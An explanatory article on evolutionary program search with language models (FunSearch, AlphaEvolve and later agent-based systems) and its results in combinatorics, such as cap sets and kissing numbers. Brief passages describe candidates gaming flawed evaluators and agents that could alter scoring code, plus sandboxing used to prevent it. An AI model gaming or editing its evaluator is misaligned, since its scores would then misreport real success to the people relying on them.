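# Discovery by evolutionary code search with automated evaluators: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

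## What is evolutionary code search, and what does an automated evaluator do?

Evolutionary code search is a method for discovering computer programs by repeated trial and selection. A large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and code, proposes changes to an existing program. A second program, the evaluator, runs each new version, checks that its output is valid and returns one or more scores, all without human judgment. The system stores high-scoring programs in a population and gives some of them back to the language model as material for the next round of proposals. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025). People have used them on open problems in combinatorics and on matrix multiplication, as well as on more routine tasks such as assigning jobs to machines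 in a data center and simplifying a circuit on a chip.

Whatever the language model writes is only a candidate until the evaluator has scored it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced FunSearch, treats the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea, and relies on the evaluator to throw out the rest. Fawzi (2026), a co-author of that paper, says in a set of lecture slides titled *FunSearch* that asking the model directly for a solution does not work because "we do not trust it". Bad candidates do no harm beyond the computing time they use, provided that the evaluator gives them bad scores. Users therefore have to trust the evaluator, which a person normally writes, instead of the model.

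Evolutionary code search relies on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a finished one takes a minute to check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observe that many problems in the mathematical sciences are "easy to evaluate" yet "hard to solve". For the large class of problems that computer scientists call NP, a proposed solution can by definition be checked quickly, however hard it is to find. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* accordingly recommends the system above all for NP-complete and NP-hard optimization, which includes many scheduling, routing and packing problems. Other questions have answers that are hard to check, such as whether a new paint will last twenty years outdoors, because no program can simply run the paint and return a number.

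An evaluator needs to be easy to run and to show which failed attempts came close. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but the result is only "right" or "wrong", so Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope in 2023. They wanted an efficient evaluator, a graded score, and a skeleton, which is a fixed, human-written part of the program into which the evolved part fits. Later systems relaxed the skeleton requirement. *EvoMaestro* (2026) requires only that solutions be executable programs and that a computable, sufficiently reliable metric can score them automatically.

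### A worked example: edges without triangles

One example task is to draw as many edges as possible between five points, numbered 1 to 5, without making a triangle. An edge joins two points, and a triangle is three points all joined to one another. A candidate for this task is a short program that takes the number of points, n, and returns a list of edges.

The evaluator runs the candidate with n = 5. It then checks all ten groups of three points and rejects the candidate if any group has all three edges drawn. Otherwise it counts the distinct edges and returns that number as the score. Evaluators for real mathematical problems are often not much longer. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for problems about large graphs: generate the graph, check the property, and return the size.

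Suppose that the language model proposes four programs.

| Rule in the program | Edges on 5 points | Result on 5 points | Result on 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join each point to the next, in a line | 4 | score 4 | score 49 |
| Do the same, then join the last point to the first, making a ring | 5 | score 5 | score 50 |
| Join two points if their numbers add up to an odd number | 6 | score 6 | score 625 |
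| Join every pair | 10 | rejected | rejected |

An evaluator that only counted edges would rank the last program first, because it draws the most. The evaluator therefore has to check that each result is valid as well as score it.

The odd-sum program joins each of the points 1, 3 and 5 to each of the points 2 and 4, which makes six edges. It never makes a triangle, because any three whole numbers include two that are both odd or both even. Their sum is even, so the program doesn't join them. The same argument holds for any number of points. The program also produces the most edges possible without a triangle. Mantel's theorem, which *Sabotaging Mantel's Theorem* (2025) describes as one of the earliest results in its branch of graph theory, puts that maximum at n²/4, rounded down, for n points, which is 6 for five points and 625 for fifty. A graph reaches the maximum only if it splits the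 points into two equal or nearly equal groups and joins every point in one group to every point in the other.

The evaluator only ran the program on five points and returned 6. A person learns that 6 is the maximum, and that the rule works for every n, by reading the program and proving something about it.

This is one reason to search for programs rather than answers. A list of six edges solves the problem for five points but not for fifty, whereas the program solves both. For a thousand points, the list would need 250,000 edges, but the program would be no longer than before. A search can aim for this generality by having the evaluator run each candidate on many values of n and combine the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call this the "generalizer mode". In the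 triangle problem, it would quickly show that the ring does not generalize, because the ring has far fewer edges than the best solution on fifty points and is itself a triangle on three.

The ring also illustrates a second reason. The traditional approach to such a problem is local search, which starts from some graph, adds or removes one edge at a time, and keeps a change if it improves the score. Starting from the five-point ring, this search halts at 5, because every missing edge would close a triangle and removing an edge lowers the score. To reach 6, it would first have to go back to the line, which scores 4. In a search over programs, however, a single edit can turn the ring into the odd-sum rule, because both programs loop over pairs of points and differ only in the condition for joining them.

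Georgiev and colleagues make the general version of this argument: many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless messy graphs on which local search gets stuck may not correspond to any simple program. Searching among programs might therefore favor structured objects. They present this explanation as plausible, not as something they have demonstrated. They also note that a call to a language model takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph, so older brute-force methods are hard to beat when scoring is very fast. To address this, they evolved programs that search for a construction (an explicit object such as a graph or a packing) within a fixed time limit, instead of programs that write one down directly. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

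For five points, this machinery is unnecessary because there are only 1,024 possible graphs, and a computer can try them all. For fifty points, the number of possible graphs has 369 digits, but to check any one of them the evaluator only has to look at 19,600 groups of three points. Mantel's theorem settles this particular problem, but many others in the same family have no such theorem, so the remaining option is to search.

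### Cheap, fast and trustworthy

Three qualities of an evaluator matter in what follows. It is *cheap* if each score takes little money or computing to produce. It is *fast* if each score arrives soon after the candidate does. It is *trustworthy* if a high score means real success at the task people care about. The triangle checker has all three, but an evaluator can have some of these qualities and lack others.

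An evaluator can return a score quickly and still be expensive to run. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. If the work splits into independent pieces, a hundred machines can return the score in about an hour, but this costs the same as running one machine for four days. By contrast, a calculation that must run step by step overnight on one ordinary processor costs almost nothing but holds up the search until morning.

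How much computing time each evaluation can take depends on how many scores the search needs. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples from its language model, and Novikov and colleagues give its limit as about 20 minutes on one processor per evaluation. A million evaluations at that limit would take about 330,000 hours (38 years) on one processor, or three months on the 150 evaluators that the FunSearch team typically ran in parallel. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so each evaluation can use far more computing time. A few thousand candidates at 100 hours each would take a few hundred thousand hours, roughly the same total as FunSearch's.

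A fast evaluator is not necessarily trustworthy. Suppose the triangle checker counted the entries in the candidate's list without looking for repeats. A program that returned the edge from 1 to 2 a thousand times would then score 1,000, with no triangle anywhere. A candidate that scores highly through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task is an evaluator exploit. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and call it a "cheating phenomenon". In some of their problems, a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator tested it only at a finite set of points. A candidate could pass the test and still break the condition between those points.

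Engineers usually have to trade the reliability of a score against the time and money it takes to get. Testing a new scheduling rule in a working data center for a month would give a credible score, but it would be expensive. A simulator, which is a computer model of the real system, gives a score much faster and for less money, but the score is only as reliable as the model is accurate.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

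The idea of evolving programs is much older than language models. Alan Turing suggested it in 1950, and from the late 1980s the computer scientist John Koza developed it into a field called genetic programming. Genetic programming already kept a population of programs, scored them automatically and selected the better ones as parents. It created new programs through mutation, which replaces a random part of a program with another random part, and crossover, which swaps parts between two programs. By 2010 Koza had listed 77 results that he considered competitive with human work.

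*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from OpenAI, describes two problems with how earlier systems changed programs. First, a researcher often had to specify by hand which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which required knowledge of the problem and limited what programs could evolve. Second, the changes were random, and a small random change to code often alters the behaviour of the whole program. The paper proposed letting a language model make the changes instead. The model it used had learned from records of edits on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so it produced the sort of edit a programmer might make.

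"Evolution through Large Models" compared a language model with random mutation on a small function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. The function was given up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and one wrong constant), all of which had to be repaired in a single mutation. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with all five present it failed in each of 100,000 trials. The language model could still repair all five. The test somewhat favors the model, because genetic programming normally gets many steps and can keep partial repairs, and because the model had probably learned from a lot of code resembling such an ordinary function. But it shows that a model can make several coordinated changes at once, which random edits do only by luck. In the paper's main experiment, the same approach started from one mediocre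 hand-made design and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots.

In December 2023, FunSearch applied this pairing, earlier used on simulated robots, to open problems in mathematics. It evolved one short Python function at a time inside a program skeleton. AlphaEvolve, in May 2025, extended the method to whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models, whereas FunSearch did not.

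Open versions came within months. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes the existing systems as closed and says they used too many samples, and it presents an open-source framework meant to fix both problems. OpenEvolve, DeepEvolve and CodeEvolve appeared the same year, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports good results with language models that anyone can download. The literature has also grown, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a survey of more than 180 papers on using language models to discover algorithms.

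Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and announced general availability on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The customer supplies a working seed program and an evaluator, which runs on the customer's own systems and sends back only the scores. Earlier systems, by default, produce each candidate program in a single request to the model, so the model can't test anything before submitting it. In one of the newest systems, *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026), a language model agent keeps working on a candidate and runs its own experiments before submitting it for formal evaluation.

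## How does the search loop work, step by step?

To start a FunSearch run, a person writes a single file containing the evaluator, the skeleton and a first version of the function to evolve. That first version can be one line that returns zero. For their mathematical problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues mostly used a greedy skeleton, which builds an object piece by piece, always adding the highest-priority piece that breaks no rule. The evolved function only assigns the priorities.

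For the triangle problem, a greedy skeleton would start with five points and no edges, go through the ten possible edges from highest priority to lowest, and add each one unless it closes a triangle. If the skeleton takes edges of equal priority in the order 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and so on, a function that returns 0 for every edge produces a star, with point 1 joined to the other four. Every remaining edge would close a triangle, so the star scores 4. A function that favors neighboring points produces the ring and scores 5, and one that favors odd sums scores 6. None of these functions can produce a triangle, because the skeleton checks every edge before adding it.

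Romera-Paredes and colleagues concede that a fixed skeleton may prevent the search from finding some good programs. They still got better results with one, because the language model no longer had to rewrite routine code, where one mistake can break the whole program.

### One cycle of FunSearch

Suppose that the population already holds the star function and the ring function. FunSearch would combine them into a prompt like this, where i and j are the two ends of an edge and i is the smaller:

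```python
def priority_v0(i, j, n):
    return 0

def priority_v1(i, j, n):
    return 1 if j - i in (1, n - 1) else 0

def priority_v2(i, j, n):
```

The prompt lists the lower-scoring function first, the higher-scoring one second, and then `priority_v2`, which has a name but no body. The language model continues the text by writing that body. A lucky continuation would be `return (i + j) % 2`, which gives 1 for odd sums and 0 for even ones. With two functions in the prompt, the model can pick up a pattern across them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two worked better than one and further functions added little.

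FunSearch draws four continuations from each prompt, which differ because of randomness in the model's output. An evaluator then runs each new function inside the skeleton, using a sandbox that blocks internet access and stops programs that take too long. The time and memory limits depend on the problem. The supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues lists 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes for the cap set problem, which asks for large sets of points with no three in a line. For bin packing, where the program must fit items into as few containers as possible, the limits are 300 seconds and 5 gigabytes.

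A function that crashes, exceeds a limit or produces an invalid result gets no score on that input. The evaluator also discards any function that calls one of the earlier versions from the prompt. The remaining functions go into the population with their scores, and later prompts can use them. The database, the evaluators and the machines that run the language model work in parallel, so one slow candidate does not delay the rest.

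### Islands, clusters and the selection formula

FunSearch divides its population into ten islands. Each island starts with a copy of the initial program, and FunSearch adds each new function to the island that supplied its prompt, so the islands develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes every program on the bottom five. It then restarts each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

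Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments instead of one large one. A population can get stuck, so that hardly any rewrite or combination of its programs gives a better program. The reset ends a stuck experiment and replaces it with a more promising one.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their scores on each separate input. If the evaluator tests graphs on 5, 6 and 7 points, every program that scores 6, 9 and 12 lands in the same cluster. Those programs probably do the same thing with different code. Without clusters, two hundred near-copies of one program could crowd all the others out of the prompts. FunSearch picks a cluster first and then a program from that cluster, favoring shorter ones.

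The chance of picking cluster i depends on its score, s_i:

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The sum runs over all the clusters on the island, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, sets how strongly the formula favors high scores. For example, three clusters with scores of 4, 5 and 6, like the star, the ring and the odd-sum graph, have chances of about 9%, 24% and 67% at T = 1, and about 2%, 12% and 87% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the best cluster is chosen almost every time, and at a very high T all three are about equally likely.

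FunSearch's actual starting temperature was 0.1, at which the cluster scoring 5 would be drawn about once in 22,000 draws. But s_i can be an average over many inputs, which makes the gaps between scores smaller and lower-scoring clusters more likely to be drawn. A program that gains one point on one of ten inputs raises its average by only 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 at T = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at T = 1. How often the search draws lower-scoring clusters therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the temperature.

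The temperature also changes during the run:

T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here T₀ is 0.1, n is the number of programs the island has stored so far, and N is 30,000. "n mod N" is the remainder when n is divided by N, so it returns to zero at every multiple of 30,000. The temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.05 after 15,000 programs and is close to zero just before 30,000, when it jumps back to 0.1. Each island selects programs more strictly as its temperature falls and less strictly after each reset.

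A reset island also restarts at T = 0.1. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that two million programs take about two days on their recommended hardware, which comes to at most 17,000 programs per island every four hours. A newly reset island therefore completes little more than half of its first temperature cycle before the next reset.

These mechanisms balance exploiting, which means continuing to work on the best program found so far, with exploring, which means using samples on weaker or stranger programs in case one of them leads further. The five-point graphs show why exploring can help. The star scores lower than the ring but already has the form of the best solution: two groups of points, with every edge running from one group to the other. It only needs a second point in the smaller group. The ring can't be divided this way, so a search that always built on the highest score would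 have discarded the better starting point.

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes three simpler ways to strike the balance: always taking the best program, picking at random among the top few, or picking at random from the whole archive. The experiments used a more selective rule 85% of the time and random picks otherwise.

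### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the cycle of prompt, candidate, score and storage, but Novikov and colleagues rebuilt nearly every part of it. The user places a comment line before and after each block of code that may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. The user no longer has to isolate one short function, and a single run can evolve several blocks in the same file.

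The language model normally outputs edits rather than a whole new program. Each edit quotes an exact passage of the current code and gives its replacement. Changing three lines in a 300-line file then takes only a few lines of output and leaves the other 297 unchanged. One answer can contain several edits. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model adds layers to an image classifier and switches its training method. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite.

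Novikov and colleagues used two models in AlphaEvolve. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional, better ones. Both received far more context than FunSearch's model, whose prompts held little besides earlier functions. An AlphaEvolve prompt can include a description of the problem, equations, research papers, and the scores and output of earlier programs. The system can randomly vary the prompt's wording to get more varied answers. It can also evolve the prompt's instructions by having a language model propose new ones and storing them in a separate database, just as it stores programs in the main one.

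Evaluation can run in stages, from easy tests to hard ones, and a candidate moves on only if it has done well enough so far. If the full test takes an hour, a quick test takes a minute, and the quick test eliminates 90% of 1,000 candidates, the whole batch takes about 117 hours of computing instead of 1,000. However, a good candidate can be eliminated because it does badly on the easy tests, and it then never reaches the full test.

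AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues report that this often helps even when the user only cares about one. They suggest this is because programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so a prompt that mixes them leads to more varied proposals. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to code into the evaluator, such as simplicity, but this weakens the evaluator's guarantee because the grade is a judgment rather than a measurement.

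To store programs, AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best candidates overall. The user chooses features that distinguish programs, such as length and memory use, and divides each feature into ranges. For example, ten ranges of length and 15 of memory use make a grid of 150 cells. A new program competes only with the program in its cell and replaces it if it scores higher. A short program that needs a lot of memory can therefore survive even if a long program that needs little memory scores much higher, and its idea stays available for later prompts.

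Novikov and colleagues do not publish the details of their version, but OpenEvolve, the open-source reimplementation, exposes all its settings. One sample configuration stores 500 programs on five islands, which occasionally pass programs around a ring. Each prompt contains three of the best programs and two chosen for diversity.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
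| Samples from the language model | on the order of a million | thousands |
| Time allowed per evaluation | up to about 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines at once |
| Scores it can optimize | one | several |

### A builder, a searcher or a general rule

The same loop can evolve different kinds of program, and the choice matters a lot in mathematics. The most direct kind builds the mathematical object being sought. FunSearch's priority functions work this way. The evaluator runs the program once to get a graph or a set of points, then scores it.

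Georgiev and colleagues call a run "search mode" when the evolved program looks for a good object, such as a graph, within a fixed time. The program's score is the score of the best object it finds. If the limit is 100 seconds and trying one graph takes a tenth of a millisecond, the program can try a million graphs. The user pays for one model call, and the trials run on cheap processors.

Each new program also starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to work best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments work best later. A record may therefore come from a chain of programs, the last of which might not come close to it from a random start. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this makes the process harder to interpret, but the final object is as easy to check as before.

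In "generalizer mode", one program has to work for every size of the problem. Researchers hope the model will find a pattern in good solutions for small cases and turn it into a formula. This is harder than finding one good object, but it can give mathematicians something to prove.

Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build an object directly work better when the object is highly symmetric, because symmetry makes the program short, and that programs that search for it work better when it is irregular. The user often can't know beforehand whether the best object is symmetric, so choosing between the two kinds of program involves some guesswork.

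### Selection rules that change during a run

A user also has to guess settings such as the number of islands or the share of exploration, and the best setting can change partway through the search. In an example from the launch post *OpenEvolve* (2025), the task was to place 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The first program arranged the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 100, the programs used a grid and scored about 2.32.

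To get past this plateau, the developer ran a second phase with a larger population, one more island and more exploration, and changed the instructions to suggest optimization techniques. The winning program then used a standard numerical optimizer to search for a solution instead of constructing one directly, and reached 2.634.

Later designs are meant to automate this sort of intervention. *ShinkaEvolve*, from 2025, is designed mainly to waste fewer evaluations. It favors parents that score well and have few offspring. All else being equal, a program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of a program with none. Before running a new program, the system compares a numerical summary of its code with summaries of the programs already on the island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects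 the program if it isn't. The system also makes more use of the language models that have recently produced improvements. Every so often, a model summarizes what has worked, and the system adds the summary to later prompts.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) makes the amount of exploration depend on recent progress. Each island keeps a running average, G, of the squares of its relative improvements, so G shrinks when nothing gets better. The probability of exploring is then

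I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G)

apart from a tiny constant under the root. With no progress, G is zero and the island explores 70% of the time. With very fast progress, the figure falls toward 10%. Taken as printed, though, the formula hardly moves at realistic speeds. Even if every new program beat the island's best by 10%, G would settle at 0.01 and the island would still explore about 65% of the time. The other two parts of the design may therefore matter more.

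One of these parts decides which island gets the next model call. It favors islands that have improved most lately but still tries the others now and then. It measures improvement as the gain in score divided by the best score on any island, so an island that goes from 100 to 110 gets far more credit than one that goes from 1 to 1.5, although the second has made the larger relative gain. When every island has stalled, the other part has a separate language model study the failed attempts and propose a new tactic, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. If progress stops altogether, *AdaEvolve* also adds new islands.

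*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also lets a language model rewrite the selection strategy. The inner loop is the usual search, in which the strategy determines which earlier program to change, which other programs to show as inspiration, and whether to request a small refinement, a new structure or an unrestricted change. The outer loop measures how much the best score has risen over a window of evaluations. If the rise is too small, a language model writes a new strategy, using the record of earlier strategies and a statistical description of the current population. The system checks that the new strategy runs and then switches to it, without discarding any programs.

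In effect, EvoX applies evolutionary code search to its own search procedure. Scoring a strategy is harder than scoring a program, because a strategy can be judged only over many evaluations, and a good one can look bad if it is adopted after the easy improvements have been made. Liu and colleagues partly correct for this by giving extra credit for improvements that start from a high score.

### Coding agents that run the search

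*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides each search cycle into four steps: retrieve earlier work, propose a candidate, evaluate it, and update the memory. Most earlier systems give the language model a narrow role in this cycle. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model only proposes candidates, while fixed rules handle retrieval and updating. CORAL gives control of those steps to coding agents, which are language models that can run programs, read files and work for hours. An agent can look up whichever earlier attempts seem relevant, test an idea privately, and submit it for scoring only when it seems ready.

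Several CORAL agents can work at once. They share folders of scored attempts, notes and reusable tools instead of sending each other messages, so a trick that one agent writes down can end up in another agent's program. Without prompting, the agents tend to settle into making small adjustments or neglect their notes. CORAL therefore interrupts them with reminders to record what they have learned and, after several rounds without improvement, to reconsider their direction.

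An agent that works for a long time also builds up a long history, which takes a lot of compute to process and can keep the agent working on its first idea. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by periodically ending the session and starting a fresh agent. The new agent has none of the old reasoning in its context, but it can query a database of every idea and candidate so far. One query can return the best candidate for each idea, which reproduces the selection rule of MAP-Elites. The agent may use that rule, combine it with others or ignore it.

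Other 2026 designs divide the work differently. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a "shepherd" agent chooses each helper's starting program. Some helpers start with no history so that they try something new, while others inherit the full history of their parent program so that they can refine that program. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes Darwin, a system that keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces each model call with a short agent session in which the agent can correct its own mistakes.

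*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) drops the population. One agent receives its latest program, the result, and a notebook that it rewrites in every round. Before writing the next program, it can make up to five lookups in a complete log of past experiments. The log holds every earlier program, but no rule picks parents from it. The method can barely be called evolutionary, since good programs influence later ones mainly through the agent's notes on them.

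On most tasks, these papers report better or cheaper results than the fixed designs they tested against. Giving the agent more freedom also makes the evaluator harder to protect. FunSearch's model could only write a function body, but an agent with access to files might find the scoring code and change it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore run the evaluator on a separate server, outside the agent's sandbox, and Qu and colleagues let their agents request a score but hide how the grader works.

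## What did it find in combinatorics and geometry?

FunSearch's best-known discovery is a large cap set. A cap set is a collection of vectors, which here are lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. There are 9 possible vectors for n = 2 and 6,561 for n = 8. No three different vectors in a cap set add up to zero. Addition works one coordinate at a time, with totals of 3 and 6 counting as 0. Equivalently, a cap set is a set of grid points with no three in a line, where a line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other.

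In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The possible sums of three of these points are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (0,2) is on a line with (0,0) and (0,1), and (2,2) is on a line with (0,0) and (1,1). No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. The card game SET is the four-dimensional version. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values, a "set" is a line, and at most 20 cards can be laid out without containing a set.

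Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. They care about the problem partly because it resembles a harder one about evenly spaced prime numbers. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that, unusually for combinatorics, experts do not agree on what the answer should be. They estimate that a brute-force search in eight dimensions would have to check around 3^1,600 possibilities.

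The skeleton is the greedy one from the triangle example, except that it skips any vector that would complete a line with two vectors already in the set. The first version of the evolved priority function returns the same number for every vector.

If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, this first version selects exactly the vectors that contain no 2. For example, changing the 2s in (0,2,1,2) to 0s gives (0,0,1,0), and changing them to 1s gives (0,1,1,1). Both come earlier in the order and lie on a line with (0,2,1,2), so the skeleton rejects it. The same argument rules out every other vector that contains a 2, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 vectors in eight dimensions.

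FunSearch started from a constant function and found a cap set of 512 points. The earlier record was 496, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). That record relied on a complicated way of combining smaller cap sets, and nobody had given FunSearch such a method. Only 4 of 140 runs produced the 512-point set. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch matched the best known sizes but did not beat them.

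The winning function raised or lowered a vector's priority depending on whether the same number appeared at matching positions counted from the front and the back. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction and saw that it resembled the Hill cap, the classical 112-point set in six dimensions.

Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, made that resemblance exact. The Hill cap stays the same if 1s and 2s are swapped in two particular coordinates. Holden replaces those two coordinates with four new ones and copies the points by a fixed rule. The 16 points with zeros in both coordinates get eight copies each, and the other 96 get four each, for a total of 128 + 384 = 512 points. The result is FunSearch's cap set, up to a change of coordinates. The record can therefore be built from a classical object with one short rule, although nobody seems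 to have applied that rule in eight dimensions before.

The rule also works on other cap sets. Holden applied it to a 236-point set in seven dimensions and got a 1,104-point set in nine dimensions, beating the previous record of 1,082. Slicing the new set by one coordinate gives layers of 512, 80 and 512 points, and both large layers are copies of FunSearch's 512-point set. Holden used OpenAI's Codex for some of the exploration. In November 2026, Holden still listed 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions.

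### From one dimension to all of them

Two cap sets can make a bigger one. Joining every vector of a cap set in m dimensions to every vector of a cap set in n dimensions gives a cap set in m + n dimensions, and its size is the product of the two sizes. The four-point set thus gives 16 points in four dimensions and 64 in six, doubling with every added dimension. Mathematicians would like to know the best growth rate that any construction can achieve. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, they define the capacity as

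C = sup c_n^(1/n)

where "sup" means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. But the much older Hill cap gives 112^(1/6), about 2.196, so the record in eight dimensions contributed nothing to the capacity problem. FunSearch's capacity record came from a different search, for objects called admissible sets.

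An admissible set is a list of patterns for assembling small cap sets into a large one. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) gives a three-dimensional example with the patterns 100, 010 and 001, where 0 stands for the block {0} and 1 stands for the block {1, 2}. The first pattern produces the vectors (1,0,0) and (2,0,0), and the three patterns together produce six vectors.

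No three of the six vectors add up to zero. If they come from three different patterns, the first coordinate has two zeros and one other number, so that coordinate doesn't sum to zero. If two come from one pattern and the third from another, the same thing happens in a different coordinate. All three can't come from one pattern, because each pattern has only two vectors.

The record constructions use blocks of several dimensions and patterns made from three symbols. Researchers choose the blocks so that certain combinations can never add up to zero: one vector from each of the three blocks, or two from block 0 and one from another. The patterns then have to guarantee that such a combination always turns up. In an admissible set,

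- every pattern has n symbols, of which exactly w are not 0, and no two patterns have their non-zero symbols in the same places;
- for any three patterns, there is a position where the symbols are {0,1,2}, {0,0,1} or {0,0,2}.

For a given n and w, more patterns produce a larger final cap set. The first condition limits the number of patterns to the number of ways to choose w places out of n, and a set that reaches this limit is called full-size. For n = 12 and w = 7, the limit is 792.

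Yves Edel used this method in 2004 to show that C is at least 2.2173. Fred Tyrrell later raised the bound to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a program that finds assignments satisfying a list of logical conditions. FunSearch evolved a priority function for picking patterns and found a full-size set of 792 patterns for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184. This search was far more reliable than the direct search in eight dimensions. Every run beat the old capacity bound, and 60% of the runs for this size found a full-size set.

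Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the code and saw that the function handled the twelve positions in four groups of three, such as positions 0, 4 and 8. They checked the set and found that rotating the symbols within any one group always turned a pattern into another pattern in the set, a symmetry nobody had asked for. They imposed this symmetry in a new search, which made the search much smaller because accepting one pattern brought in up to 80 others. They could then reach sizes that had been out of range. The new search found a full-size set for n = 15 and w = 10, which gave 2.2194, and a partial set of 237,984 patterns for n = 24 and w = 17, which gave 2.2202.

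The bound is a growth rate, so the increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 compounds with each added dimension. It multiplies the guaranteed size by about 2.7 in 1,000 dimensions and by about 20,000 in 10,000 dimensions. But the best proven upper bound is about 2.756, and FunSearch closed only 0.4% of the distance to it.

### What happened to the capacity record

FunSearch's capacity bound stood until August 2025, when *X-evolve* (2025), another evolutionary system built on a language model, raised it to 2.2203 by finding 1,270,863 patterns for n = 27 and w = 19. The search used the symmetry found in the FunSearch work and raised the bound by a twentieth as much as FunSearch had, so the approach may have been nearing its limit.

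The larger gains of 2026 came from new constructions. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that no fixed cap set has the best possible growth rate, because copies of it can always be combined into a construction that grows faster than their plain product. Eric Naslund announced a lower bound of 2.22175 on C, and in November Lu proved that C is greater than 2.2292.

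Lu's construction allows small blocks to contain lines, whereas earlier constructions required every block to be a cap set. To make up for this, Lu chooses the patterns so that any three vectors adding up to zero share the same pattern at every level of the construction, then fills in the remaining coordinates with a cap set. The patterns come from a family of 352 sets that Paul Erdős and four co-authors built for a related problem. Lu feeds each improved bound back into the construction to improve the next one, for nine rounds.

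| Source of the bound | Capacity is at least |
|---|---|
| Edel, 2004 | 2.2173 |
| Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 2023, n = 12 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, 2023, n = 15 | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, 2023, n = 24 | 2.2202 |
| *X-evolve*, 2025 | 2.2203 |
| Naslund, 2026 | 2.22175 |
| Lu, 2026 | 2.2292 |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues called their gain the largest in 20 years. Lu's gain, from the same starting point of 2.2180, is about five times as large.

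### Kissing numbers

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, up from a few in earlier work. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. The most quoted improvement was on the kissing number problem, which Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694.

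AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where six coins fit around a seventh, and 12 in three. Mathematicians know its exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 balls for some 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found one with 592. The proven upper limit is 868.

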